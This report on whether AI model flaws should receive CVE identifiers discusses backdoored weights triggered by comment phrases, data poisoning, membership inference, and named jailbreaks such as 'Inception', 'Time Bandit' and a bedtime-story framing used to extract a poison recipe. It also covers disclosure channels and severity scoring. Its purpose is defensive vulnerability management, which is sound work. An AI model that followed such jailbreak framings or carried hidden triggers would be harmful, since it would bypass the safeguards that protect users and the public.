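Sidhpurwala and colleagues list the unauthorised release of personal information among their examples of lost confidentiality. It fits the CVE definition because it is a negative impact on confidentiality that someone can cause deliberately. This is the clearest case for an ID that names a model. The ID would also be useful, because people who had downloaded the weights could delete them, and the hospital would know which release to investigate.

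The case is weaker if the text came from a public website, since the attacker learns nothing secret. The harm from a membership inference attack, in which someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data, depends on what that data contains. The attack reveals very little if the model was trained on encyclopedia articles, but if the data came from an HIV clinic, knowing that a person's record was in it could be as harmful as reading the record.

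#### A hallucination

A chatbot that invents a court case may harm the lawyer who cites it, but this isn't a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition because nobody has exploited anything. The program's working group was already asking about unreliable output in 2024. *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) includes two questions on the subject. One was whether poor output could be a vulnerability at all, and the other was about a model trained on medical conditions that gives bad results because a company uses it for business.

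CWE-1434, the type for model settings that cause too many errors, doesn't change the verdict unless an attacker can exploit the errors.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a model's false output. If a coding assistant repeatedly recommends the same nonexistent package, someone can publish malware under that name for developers to install. CNAs must not assign a CVE ID to general-purpose malware, but an assistant that installs packages without checking them could itself have a vulnerability. The cause would be the automatic installation, which the supplier can change even if the model still makes up package names.

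#### A backdoored weights file

Suppose someone breaks into a model-sharing site and replaces a popular coding model with a copy that inserts a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in a comment. The rule on maliciously modified products lets CNAs treat this as a vulnerability. Users can compare their copy with the genuine one and delete it if it doesn't match. A CVE ID would give them a name to search for, so a CNA should normally assign one.

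Three variations are less clear:

- If an attacker publishes a malicious model under a new name, nobody has modified a legitimate product. It is closer to general-purpose malicious code, which can't have an ID.
- If researchers release a backdoored model as a demonstration, the CVE Program forbids an ID, because CNAs must not number flaws that someone has built in for education or research.
- If the provider unknowingly trained its own model on poisoned web pages, the official file is the bad one, so there is no genuine copy to compare it with. The rule on modified products fits awkwardly, but the general definition still covers a hidden trigger that an attacker can use.

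Proof may be hard to get in all of these cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* warns that attacks on models can remain hidden for long periods, because most security tools are built for software that behaves predictably. A CNA needs reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, so a suspicion that a model has an undiscovered trigger isn't enough.

### The CVE AI Working Group

CNAs that have to decide such cases have had little official help. The CVE Program published one blog post, *CVE and AI-related Vulnerabilities*, on 9 July 2024. Sidhpurwala and colleagues cite it when they acknowledge that judging reports about models brings additional challenges. According to the program's notes from August 2024, the post was meant to start a series on which AI flaws are in and out of scope. CNAs of last resort kept getting the same types of question, so the working group was collecting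 examples to base its "guardrails" on. The group considered a vulnerability in an AI tool straightforward.

By December, a Board member was warning that outside organisations might shape the scope of CVE for AI if the program didn't define it soon, according to the CVE Program (2024). Progress after that was slow:

| Date | What the group was doing |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2025 | Drafting a document for the Board, which would guide CNAs once there was consensus |
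| 22 January 2025 | Reporting mixed survey results, and trying to agree on terms such as "model", "system" and "parameters" |
| 28 May 2025 | Circulating draft guidance, and planning tags to mark AI-related records |
| 25 June 2025 | Writing a playbook for triage and assignment, with a first draft due on 7 July |
| 1 October 2025 | Asking the Board for comments on the draft playbook |

The entries come from the CVE Program's minutes for 8 January, its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January, and its minutes for May, June and October.

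The draft playbook, which emphasized applications rather than models, was meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should have CVE IDs. In October 2025, the Board was still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. There was also broad support for adding case studies to the CVE website, with CNAs contributing examples.

The program doesn't appear to have published the playbook since then. At the end of that October, the CVE Program listed AI-related vulnerabilities among the topics it needed to cover in more depth at its next workshop. Its July 2026 forum was about using AI to discover vulnerabilities, and organisers presented it as a chance to listen rather than to announce policy, according to the program's notes.

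The working group's position is weaker than NVIDIA's. Its statement that "most issues arise in applications" allows that a minority of flaws belong to models, while NVIDIA argues that nearly all flaws can't. The minutes are therefore not official support for refusing model-level IDs.

### The case for IDs on models

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat have made the most developed proposal for model-level IDs. They define an AI security vulnerability in nearly the same words as the first half of the CVE definition, and exclude flaws in the platform and supporting libraries because the CVE process already covers those. That leaves mostly flaws in the model, namely leaked information, poisoned data, and weights maliciously changed through further training.

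They argue that security flaws in a model are static, like those in software. The flaw exists when the provider releases the model, even if nobody has found it yet, and a leaked medical letter is a leak in any year. People's views of what is harmful or biased change over time, so a joke may become offensive later. This difference gives CNAs a principled reason to assign CVE identifiers to some model flaws without having to assign them to every objectionable output.

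They also argue that when a model has a flaw comparable to one in software, it would be wasteful to ignore the disclosure system that the software industry took decades to build, which is flawed but works. They say many providers of free models have an obscure process for handling reports, or none, and they complain of silent fixes and discouraged reporters. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies because finding and fixing AI flaws depends on vendors receiving and rewarding reports.

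Keller writes that without shared names, findings are scattered across blogs, code repositories and separate advisories, and suppliers use different labels for the same issue. Security teams then struggle to remove duplicates, and scanners have no clear target to look for. Mann and Christey had much the same problem with NFS in 1999.

Another argument is that naming only the application can hide the model provider's responsibility. Suppose 200 companies build assistants on one model that is unusually easy to manipulate. If CVE records always name the application, there could be up to 200 records and none that names the model. Each company would appear to have made its own mistake, and a customer choosing a model could not learn from the CVE list that this one was a common factor. The companies may all have made mistakes, but only the provider can improve the model for everybody.

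Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede an important point to NVIDIA, however: a model's flaw may never matter in a given product, which is why they write about flaws in AI *systems*. If a model can generate unsafe images but an application uses it only for text, that application has no vulnerability. The same is true of ordinary software libraries, yet their flaws still get CVE IDs. A program that includes a faulty image library but never opens images isn't at risk from the flaw, and users can find that out only because the flaw has an ID.

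### Two separate disagreements

People who argue about model-level CVE IDs often combine the question of whether learned behaviour can meet the definition of a vulnerability with the question of whether an ID would help anyone.

| | Can learned behaviour be a vulnerability? | Would a CVE ID for a model help? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Almost never, apart from deliberate poisoning | No, with the same possible exception |
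| Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Yes, if it harms confidentiality or integrity | Yes |
| Keller | Hard to define, because behaviour varies with the context | Some shared identifier would, but it needn't be a CVE ID |

NVIDIA's first two premises concern the definition of a vulnerability and its last two concern the usefulness of an ID, so it can be wrong about one and right about the other. The hospital's model meets the definition whether or not an ID would be useful. Conversely, a famous jailbreak might benefit from a shared name even though it isn't a vulnerability.

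One can also accept that these flaws are vulnerabilities but want a different system for them. Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026) describes poisoning, evasion and backdoors as a new class of vulnerability that CVE "was never designed to describe". It reports that Palo Alto Networks proposed a separate sharing framework for AI threats on 15 January 2026.

Under the rules, a CNA decides whether a vulnerability exists without considering whether an ID would be useful. It considers usefulness later, when it assesses whether people outside the provider need to act or evaluate their risk. A CNA that rejects a report because an ID "wouldn't help" has therefore not shown that there is no vulnerability, and the reporter should ask it to decide that first.

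NVIDIA's worry about noise still deserves weight, because people can produce jailbreaks by the thousand and each record takes somebody's time. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security partly answered this worry at the July 2026 forum. According to the CVE Program's record, he said that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that a growing list doesn't by itself mean the work has become unmanageable. A name is useful only if two people can tell that they are using it for the same thing, though. They can compare copies of a backdoored file, but they may not be able to agree on what they have named if a manipulation works on one day's version of a chatbot and only half works on the next day's.

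## What a single identifier for a model flaw would cover

If a CNA accepts that a flaw in a model's learned behaviour is a vulnerability, it must still decide what the CVE ID refers to. Under the CVE Program's rules, every record must identify at least one affected product, using details such as its supplier, name, versions and dates. For a model flaw there are five candidates:

| ID attached to | What it would cover | Main difficulty |
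|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Every model trained that way | Usually nobody owns it |
| Training data | Every model trained on that data | Providers often keep it secret, and it's hard to trace a behaviour to it |
| Weights file | One file and its exact copies | Fine-tuned copies may have different weights |
| Named model version | Whatever the provider serves under that name | The provider may change the model but keep the name |
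| Product built on the model | One application, with its filters and permissions | Other applications with the same model may need their own IDs |

### Numbering an algorithm

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) works through two thought experiments, one about an algorithm and one about a trained model. Its examples are classifiers, not chatbots.

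The algorithm was gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had published a note on it, VU#425163, in March 2020, which three of the paper's four authors helped write. According to the note, an attacker can make a tiny change to an input that causes the model to give it a completely different label. In one demonstration, stickers on a road made a Tesla change lanes.

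CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. Training a model on altered inputs makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. CERT/CC didn't notify any suppliers, because its note wasn't about a specific product.

Spring and colleagues found that a CVE ID for this flaw would give defenders little to act on:

- **Severity.** CVSS scores assume a reasonable worst case. Since the algorithm might help to steer a car, the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. The authors suspected that the scoring system was at fault.
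- **Detection.** No list shows which products use which algorithms, and scanners probably couldn't tell. The ID might have no practical effect because nobody would match it to a system in use.
- **Repair.** There was no patch, yet many organisations require their staff to fix any flaw with a CVE ID promptly.

The main benefit would be that some owners might realise they had taken on more risk than they thought, and either add protections or stop using the system.

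The rules of the time favoured a single ID, because there was no known secure way to train a model with gradient descent. The current rules have the same provision. MD5 already had an ID, but a body is responsible for its published standard, and nobody owns gradient descent. Several CERT/CC analysts thought the flaw belonged in CWE, and the paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change. The analysts seem to have the better case, since an ID this broad wouldn't lead anyone to a safer product.

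### Numbering a trained model

For the other experiment, Spring and colleagues invented the identifier "CVE-tee". Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two image-recognition models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Both models were trained on COCO, a public image dataset.

Assigning an identifier to a trained model is easier than assigning one to an algorithm, because a trained model has a version and can stay in use for years. Defenders also get more specific advice when the identifier covers a trained model. For example, a site that relies on one of these models could require everyone to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, which an attacker could fool only with a pattern of heat.

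The drawback is the number of models, since one algorithm can produce a great many. Faster R-CNN alone had several implementations. The paper suggested that some versions might be similar enough to share an ID, but it didn't propose a test for this. At the time, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had unresolved CVE IDs, most of them probably rated critical. Researchers might have stopped sharing models if they saw an ID as a black mark.

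Spring and colleagues called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary" and made no strong recommendation for or against either kind of ID, but they thought both would get machine learning researchers and security staff talking. They expected model flaws to add no more than several hundred IDs a year. That now looks low, since a single jailbreak could account for dozens, depending on how a CNA counts copies.

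### One jailbreak, 43 models

Suppose a company called Ostrell publishes the weights of a base model. Forty developers each fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) and publish the result. Two unrelated companies have each trained a model from scratch. One jailbreak works on all 43 models, and a CNA has accepted it as a vulnerability.

| How the CNA sees the 43 models | Rule | IDs |
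|---|---|---|
| The forty copies share the base model's vulnerable code | 4.2.13 | 3 |
| Only copies that still contain the original weights share it | 4.2.13 | 18, if there are 25 such copies |
| Each model's weights are separate code | 4.2.13 | 43 |
| It is unclear whether any of them share code | 4.2.13 | 43 |
| All 43 depend on a training method that nobody can use securely | 4.2.14 | 1 |

A flaw found in a base model, 40 fine-tuned copies of it and two unrelated models could need 18 IDs, because developers commonly fine-tune a model in one of two ways. Some add a small set of new weights and leave the originals alone, while others adjust all the weights. If 25 developers added new weights, their copies would share one ID with the base model. The other 15 copies and the two unrelated models would each need their own, which adds 17.

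Some evidence supports treating all copies of a model as shared code. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, created jailbreak prompts on several base models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts worked significantly better on models descended from the one used to create them than on models from other families. A copy can therefore inherit a weakness even if fine-tuning has changed its weights. But fine-tuning may also remove a weakness, so somebody would have to test each copy before listing it as affected.

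Two unrelated models with a similar symptom should have separate IDs, because the symptom doesn't prove that they share a flaw. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes two model-training tools that load files in the same unsafe way. The tools have different code, and their flaws have separate identifiers.

#### Retraining every copy

Retraining makes it harder to judge whether flaws are independently fixable. If Ostrell retrains its base model, the forty existing copies remain vulnerable until their developers act. Each developer could train its own copy to resist the jailbreak without waiting for Ostrell. Under a literal reading of the test, there are 41 independent flaws.

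However, every browser that includes a faulty image library also needs its own update, and any browser maker could repair its copy first. The browsers still share one CVE ID because they share the vulnerable code. A flaw that needs forty separate repairs may therefore still be a single vulnerability.

A browser maker can usually insert a repaired library, but a developer who starts again from Ostrell's retrained model has to repeat the fine-tuning and check the result. The jailbreak might then fail on one fine-tuned copy and still work occasionally on another. A single record can show this by listing each copy as a separate product with its own versions.

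Three IDs therefore seem best. If the copies later turn out to have different flaws, the CNA can split an ID. Starting with 43 and merging them later would mean rejecting 40 published IDs, some already cited in advisories. Unfortunately, the rules recommend separate IDs when a CNA is unsure whether products share code, so a cautious CNA might well choose 43.

#### How CERT/CC counted

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers both jailbreaks in one note, with a sub-number for each technique. One jailbreak, "Inception", asked a model to imagine a scenario inside another scenario, and worked on eight companies' services. The other began by asking how the model should *not* reply, and worked on seven. Almost the same wording worked on all the affected services. Assigning a separate CVE ID to each technique on each service would have produced as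 many as 15 IDs.

Counting by technique kept the list short, but the note gives little information about individual services. It has 14 status entries for seven companies, 13 of them "Unknown". The other lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the Inception jailbreak, although the note's description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. In its statement, DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak, not "an architectural-level vulnerability". Its status seems to reflect a disagreement about definitions rather than a test in which the jailbreak failed.

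### A flaw that appears only sometimes

The same jailbreak can work on one attempt and fail on the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose Ostrell's jailbreak works in 3 of 100 attempts before an update and in none of 300 afterwards. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is now *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

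(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. The update probably helped, because if it had changed nothing, all three successes would have had only a 1.5% chance of falling in the first 100 of the 400 attempts. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that a 1% rate still gives an attacker a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, Ostrell would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

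These figures also depend on what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged them, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Two testers with the same outputs could therefore disagree about whether an update worked.

Automated attacks that search for a working prompt add more variation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports three runs of one such search against the same unchanged model. The average correlation between the runs' results was 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Two sets of judgments on identical answers had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack rather than the grading. An attack that worked last month may therefore fail today even if the model has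 not changed.

Repeating one prompt 300 times also tests only that prompt. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit", which set the conversation in a historical period and worked best with the 1800s and 1900s. An update that blocked only those two centuries could pass a narrow test while the jailbreak still worked with other periods.

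#### Writing "fixed" in the record

The CVE rules recommend listing fixed versions but don't define a test for "fixed", so a CNA could list Ostrell's updated model as fixed. It would be more accurate to report that the published prompt succeeded in none of 300 attempts at default settings, compared with 3 in 100 before. Spring and colleagues use "fix" for removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system, and "mitigation" for reducing a flaw's impact without removing it. Retraining seems closer to a mitigation. CERT/CC also wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated" Time Bandit, but gave no repaired version or date.

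Suppose someone later gets two successes in 1,000 attempts on the updated model. The rule on incomplete fixes (4.2.8) lets the CNA assign a new ID or keep the old one. If the same prompt still works, it makes more sense to keep the old ID and mark the updated version as affected. A new ID is more useful if the attacker needs a technique that the update didn't address.

A model might refuse to write a poison recipe as a play but write it as a bedtime story, which falls between these cases. If the CNA can't tell whether the two requests exploit independently fixable flaws, it should assign one ID.

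### Versions that change without a new name

A list of affected versions helps only if users know which version they have. Hosted models often have two kinds of name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", an alias that the provider can point to a newer model, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a snapshot that is meant to stay the same. The weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can change without notice.

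Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A CVE record that gave only that name could refer to any of them. They also checked what nine providers make public:

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Documentation of snapshots that customers can select | 5 |
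| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model they reach is the one in its safety report | 0 |

Even if an identifier names a specific snapshot, the provider can still change the filters or instructions around it. The same weights can also behave differently at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Hosts also withdraw models at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon kept listing it for another 143 days. During that time, a record that described the vulnerable model as withdrawn would have been wrong for Amazon's customers.

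*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 hosted models. The researchers sent each model the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 models. Most models showed no change, so snapshots may be fairly stable in practice. But the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it could miss a filter that acts only on harmful requests. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

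A later update can also undo a repair. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) warn in *Test Before You Deploy* that silent updates can weaken a model's safety constraints. A record that lists a hosted model as fixed from 14 May may therefore be out of date by August.

### What a provider would have to publish

For "affected" and "fixed" to mean much, a provider would need to publish at least four things:

1. **Snapshot names.** Each answer should come with the name of the snapshot that produced it. The provider should also publish a dated list of the snapshots behind each alias.
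2. **A log of other changes.** This should give the date of every change to the system's instructions, filters and routing, which determines which model handles a request.
3. **A hash of any downloadable weights.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Users can calculate it themselves to check whether they have the affected file.
4. **The test behind the word "fixed".** This should include the prompts, settings, number of attempts and successes, and how the testers judged the answers. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the provider could show them to the CNA privately.

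Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a hosting company that already identifies each deployed model by a hash and keeps old versions available. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes separate signatures and version numbers for a system's weights, settings and code, so that users can tell which part has changed. A hash is less useful for a model with secret weights, because outsiders have no file to check and must trust the provider.

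More detailed forms won't help if the entries are vague. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that CVE suits static flaws in code, and proposes a separate AI database with fields for the model's version, the root cause and the flaw's status. In the paper's worked example, the version is "2017" and the affected products are "Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services". A customer of either company couldn't tell from that entry whether a particular model was affected.

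### Ordinary records have gaps too

CVE already allows for these difficulties in ordinary software. A record may list a product's status as "unknown", even permanently if nobody has investigated it. Dates can replace version numbers, as they did for Kiro Web. Microsoft gave no version number for EchoLeak, and MITRE entered "n/a" as the version for LangChain. GitHub and the NVD disagree about which versions of Langflow are vulnerable. Ordinary patches can also be incomplete, so CVE has a rule about them. The IDs are still useful because they let people tell which flaw they are discussing.

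This is a good reason not to demand more precision from AI providers than from everyone else. It applies best to published weights, because anyone with Ostrell's old and new weights can run the jailbreak 3,000 times on each, just as anyone can install Langflow 1.8.2 and try the attack. A hash identifies the file exactly, so a weights file is probably the easiest of the five candidates to assign a CVE identifier to.

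The reply is weaker for hosted models because outsiders can't repeat the test once a provider has withdrawn a snapshot, so "unknown" may stay in the record permanently. It is still reasonable to assign an identifier to a dated snapshot if the provider keeps it available to testers for a while. If the flaw depends on the filters or permissions around the model, the record should name the product instead of the model, because the same weights may be harmless elsewhere.

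## Other ways to record flaws that CVE does not take

Suppose a researcher finds that asking for a bedtime story gets three companies' chatbots to explain how to make a poison. An ordinary jailbreak like this usually doesn't qualify for a CVE ID, because it doesn't give anyone access to data or systems they shouldn't reach. The researcher can report it in several other ways, but none does everything a CVE ID can do.

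A CVE ID gives a flaw a unique public name. Someone other than the affected company can assign the ID, at least on appeal. The product's users can find the record and learn about the flaw, and the record can link to a fix.

### Channels that reporters can use now

The first step is to tell the provider, because only the provider of a hosted model can retrain it or tighten its filters. But the right address can be hard to find, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI has one form for content that breaks its policies and another, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, for security flaws. Google's bounty programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

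Providers also tend not to share the reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The researcher would have to contact all three companies, and their customers might never hear about the jailbreak.

CERT/CC is a better choice for a jailbreak that affects several providers. It has published notes on jailbreaks, including "Inception" and "Time Bandit", and each note has a public number. CERT/CC doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a provider to play down a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes an earlier case in which a security firm found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about it in 2019, but the flaw never got a CVE ID. However, the notes can contain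 little information about fixes. In the note on Inception, nearly every company's status was "Unknown".

Two public databases also accept reports about any company's AI. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts entries under security, ethics and performance, so it can include a biased hiring model as well as a jailbreak. The AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly collects harmful events that have appeared in the news. If someone used the bedtime-story jailbreak to poison a neighbour and a newspaper covered it, the crime would belong in the AIID, while the jailbreak itself would fit better in AVID.

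| Where to report | Public name | Neutral assigner | Notice to everyone affected | Link to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety channel | Usually none | No | No, only the provider learns of it | The provider can fix the flaw, but may not announce it |
| CERT/CC | Yes, if it publishes a note | Yes | Yes, it contacts suppliers and publishes the note | Only if suppliers supply the details |
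| AVID | Yes, for the flaw | Yes | Only people who look it up | Depends on the entry |
| AIID | Yes, for the event | Yes | Only people who look it up | Not its purpose |

Longpre and colleagues found no process at AVID or the AIID for passing reports on to affected companies, so filing with either one doesn't replace reporting the flaw to the provider. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty platform for AI flaws, does coordinate between finders and providers.

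### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form, so that a reporter can send one report to several organisations. It responds to five problems they found in the existing systems.

| Problem | Finding | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a channel | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms | A page listing 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
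| Knowing what it accepts | Some forms take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents | Accepts any kind of flaw and sorts it afterwards |
| Giving the right details | Forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE's for attacks on AI) | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
| Reaching everyone affected | Eight of the 12 systems share reports or coordinate with others | One report that can go to many recipients |
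| Handling illegal evidence | Only the AIID's form gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities |

Short reporting forms often leave out details that providers need. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or provide a box for other details. To reproduce a flaw, a developer also needs to know the model's version and whether the reporter used the developer's website, its API or another company's product. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the flaw is already public, which helps recipients decide what to handle first.

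FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The bedtime story has not harmed anyone yet but could be misused, so the form would presumably classify it as a vulnerability, although a CNA would probably not call it one.

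The reporter then names the affected models and describes the flaw. FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the models' developers, CERT/CC and the public databases. The reporter chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends a machine-readable copy to each chosen recipient's programming interface or official email address. It can convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses. Reporters can instead download the file and handle everything themselves.

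FLARE-AI works well for notifying providers, since our researcher could tell all three companies, CERT/CC and AVID at once. But it doesn't keep a central store of reports or publish them. Its identifiers are for reports rather than flaws, so if another researcher discovered the same bedtime story a week later, the second report would have a different identifier. The jailbreak would get a public name only if a recipient such as CERT/CC gave it one. A provider that receives a report also doesn't have to fix anything.

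There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The security researchers among them used early versions to report real flaws they had found. The experts' feedback led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Several organisations have promised to connect to the system. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. Some of the team work for organisations that receive reports, including CERT/CC and Hugging Face, which may help adoption but makes an outside evaluation more important.

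### Coordinated flaw disclosure

FLARE-AI accepts "flaws" as well as vulnerabilities, an idea Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024. They defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This covers bias and other problems that don't involve an attacker.

Cattell and colleagues wanted people who report model flaws to meet a statistical standard, because models are expected to make some errors. A report that a spam filter missed one email gives the filter's maker very little information, while a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is far more useful. They accepted that some errors are serious enough to matter even if they happen only once.

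The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes an extended model card, a document that explains what the model is for and where its limits lie.
2. The reporter shows that the model behaves in a way that falls outside the card, and an automated system helps to check the result.
3. If the two sides disagree, an independent panel decides.
4. If people commonly use the model for something the card doesn't mention, its scope can expand to include that use.

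Accepted flaws would go into a system called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. In principle, each flaw would have a shared name, and the panel would judge it neutrally. The panel is the most attractive part because the provider wouldn't have the last word on its own product. But the provider would still write the card, and if the card were vague, the panel would have little to judge against.

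Organisers tried the process at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in August 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistical evidence through a special platform, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the event showed the approach can work at scale. However, Ghosh is an author of both papers. A company defending a commercial product may also cooperate less than conference organisers.

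The proposed list of flaws doesn't appear to have gone into operation, but the word "flaw" caught on. FLARE-AI defines a flaw differently, as something that lets somebody violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The second half of the CVE definition is similar but requires a *security* policy. The bedtime story therefore counts as a flaw under FLARE-AI even if the provider never published a model card.

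### A separate list of AI-CVE identifiers

Fazelnia and colleagues propose a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with "AI-CVE" identifiers and 15 fields per record. Many of the fields resemble those in a CVE record, such as the supplier, description and references. The entry for the model would add details such as its architecture, training data and software requirements. Other fields would explain the root cause and how to reduce the danger.

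Organisations modelled on CNAs would assign the identifiers. A new list of weakness types, AI-CWE, would start with four broad classes, including poor data filtering and missing privacy safeguards. Fazelnia and colleagues also suggest reassessing severity scores as a model changes, though they acknowledge that constant monitoring would be expensive and that it isn't clear how often to update the scores.

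Their example record covers a membership inference attack and recommends three defences, such as showing users only the model's most likely answers instead of a score for every possible answer. This is more helpful than many CVE records, which may not mention a fix. However, its example identifier, "2024-1234", is easy to mistake for CVE-2024-1234.

The main objection to a second scheme is that it would split the tracking of flaws. EchoLeak, for instance, was a prompt injection flaw in an application built on a model, so it could appear in both lists. Security teams would have to check both and match the entries, the kind of work Mann and Christey created the CVE list to avoid.

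In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks proposed extending CVE instead, by integrating new AI standards into the CVE Program, because organisations already use it widely. Rootshell wrongly described the proposal as a separate framework. The company points out that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favours using existing systems to share information about AI vulnerabilities. It overstates the problem when it writes that CVE excludes backdoored models. CVE generally doesn't cover models that were malicious from the start, but the current rules let CNAs assign an ID when someone has tampered with a legitimate model.

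The CVE Program may not expand soon. Participants in its July 2026 forum on AI supported more work on data standards, but the program recorded no clear consensus on how far broader changes should go.

Ordinary software already has a similar problem with competing lists. According to SC Media, new systems for allocating vulnerability numbers appeared after the CVE Program nearly lost its US funding in April 2025. Katie Noble of the CVE Board and other experts thought close coordination could prevent fragmentation. Haiman Wong explains in the R Street Institute's *Europe’s GCVE Raises Concerns Over Fragmentation in Vulnerability Databases* that GCVE, one of the newer systems, is meant to map back to CVE rather than replace it.

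An AI list could do the same by citing the CVE ID wherever one exists. Limiting the list to flaws that CVE does not take would cause even less confusion. The bedtime story would then have one identifier, from the AI list, and EchoLeak would have only its CVE ID. Nobody appears to be running such a list yet.

### Scoring the severity of jailbreaks

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the draft came out when Anthropic brought back its model Claude Fable 5, which it had briefly suspended because of export controls. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, after concluding that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks.

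The scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the score is lower.
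- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, whereas one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets zero.

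Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if there is no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, however easy it is to use. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples, including a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a basic database attack that any tutorial explains, rated CJS-0.

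Anthropic measures a jailbreak's capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment, so the same jailbreak can have different ratings at different times. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have helped an attacker a great deal, but one that finds it today gives the attacker nothing, because every scanner can detect it.

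A rating could also change over time, so it isn't much use without its date. If a reporter keeps a jailbreak secret and someone later leaks it, its discoverability score rises. The capability gain falls if other companies release models that can do the same work without a jailbreak.

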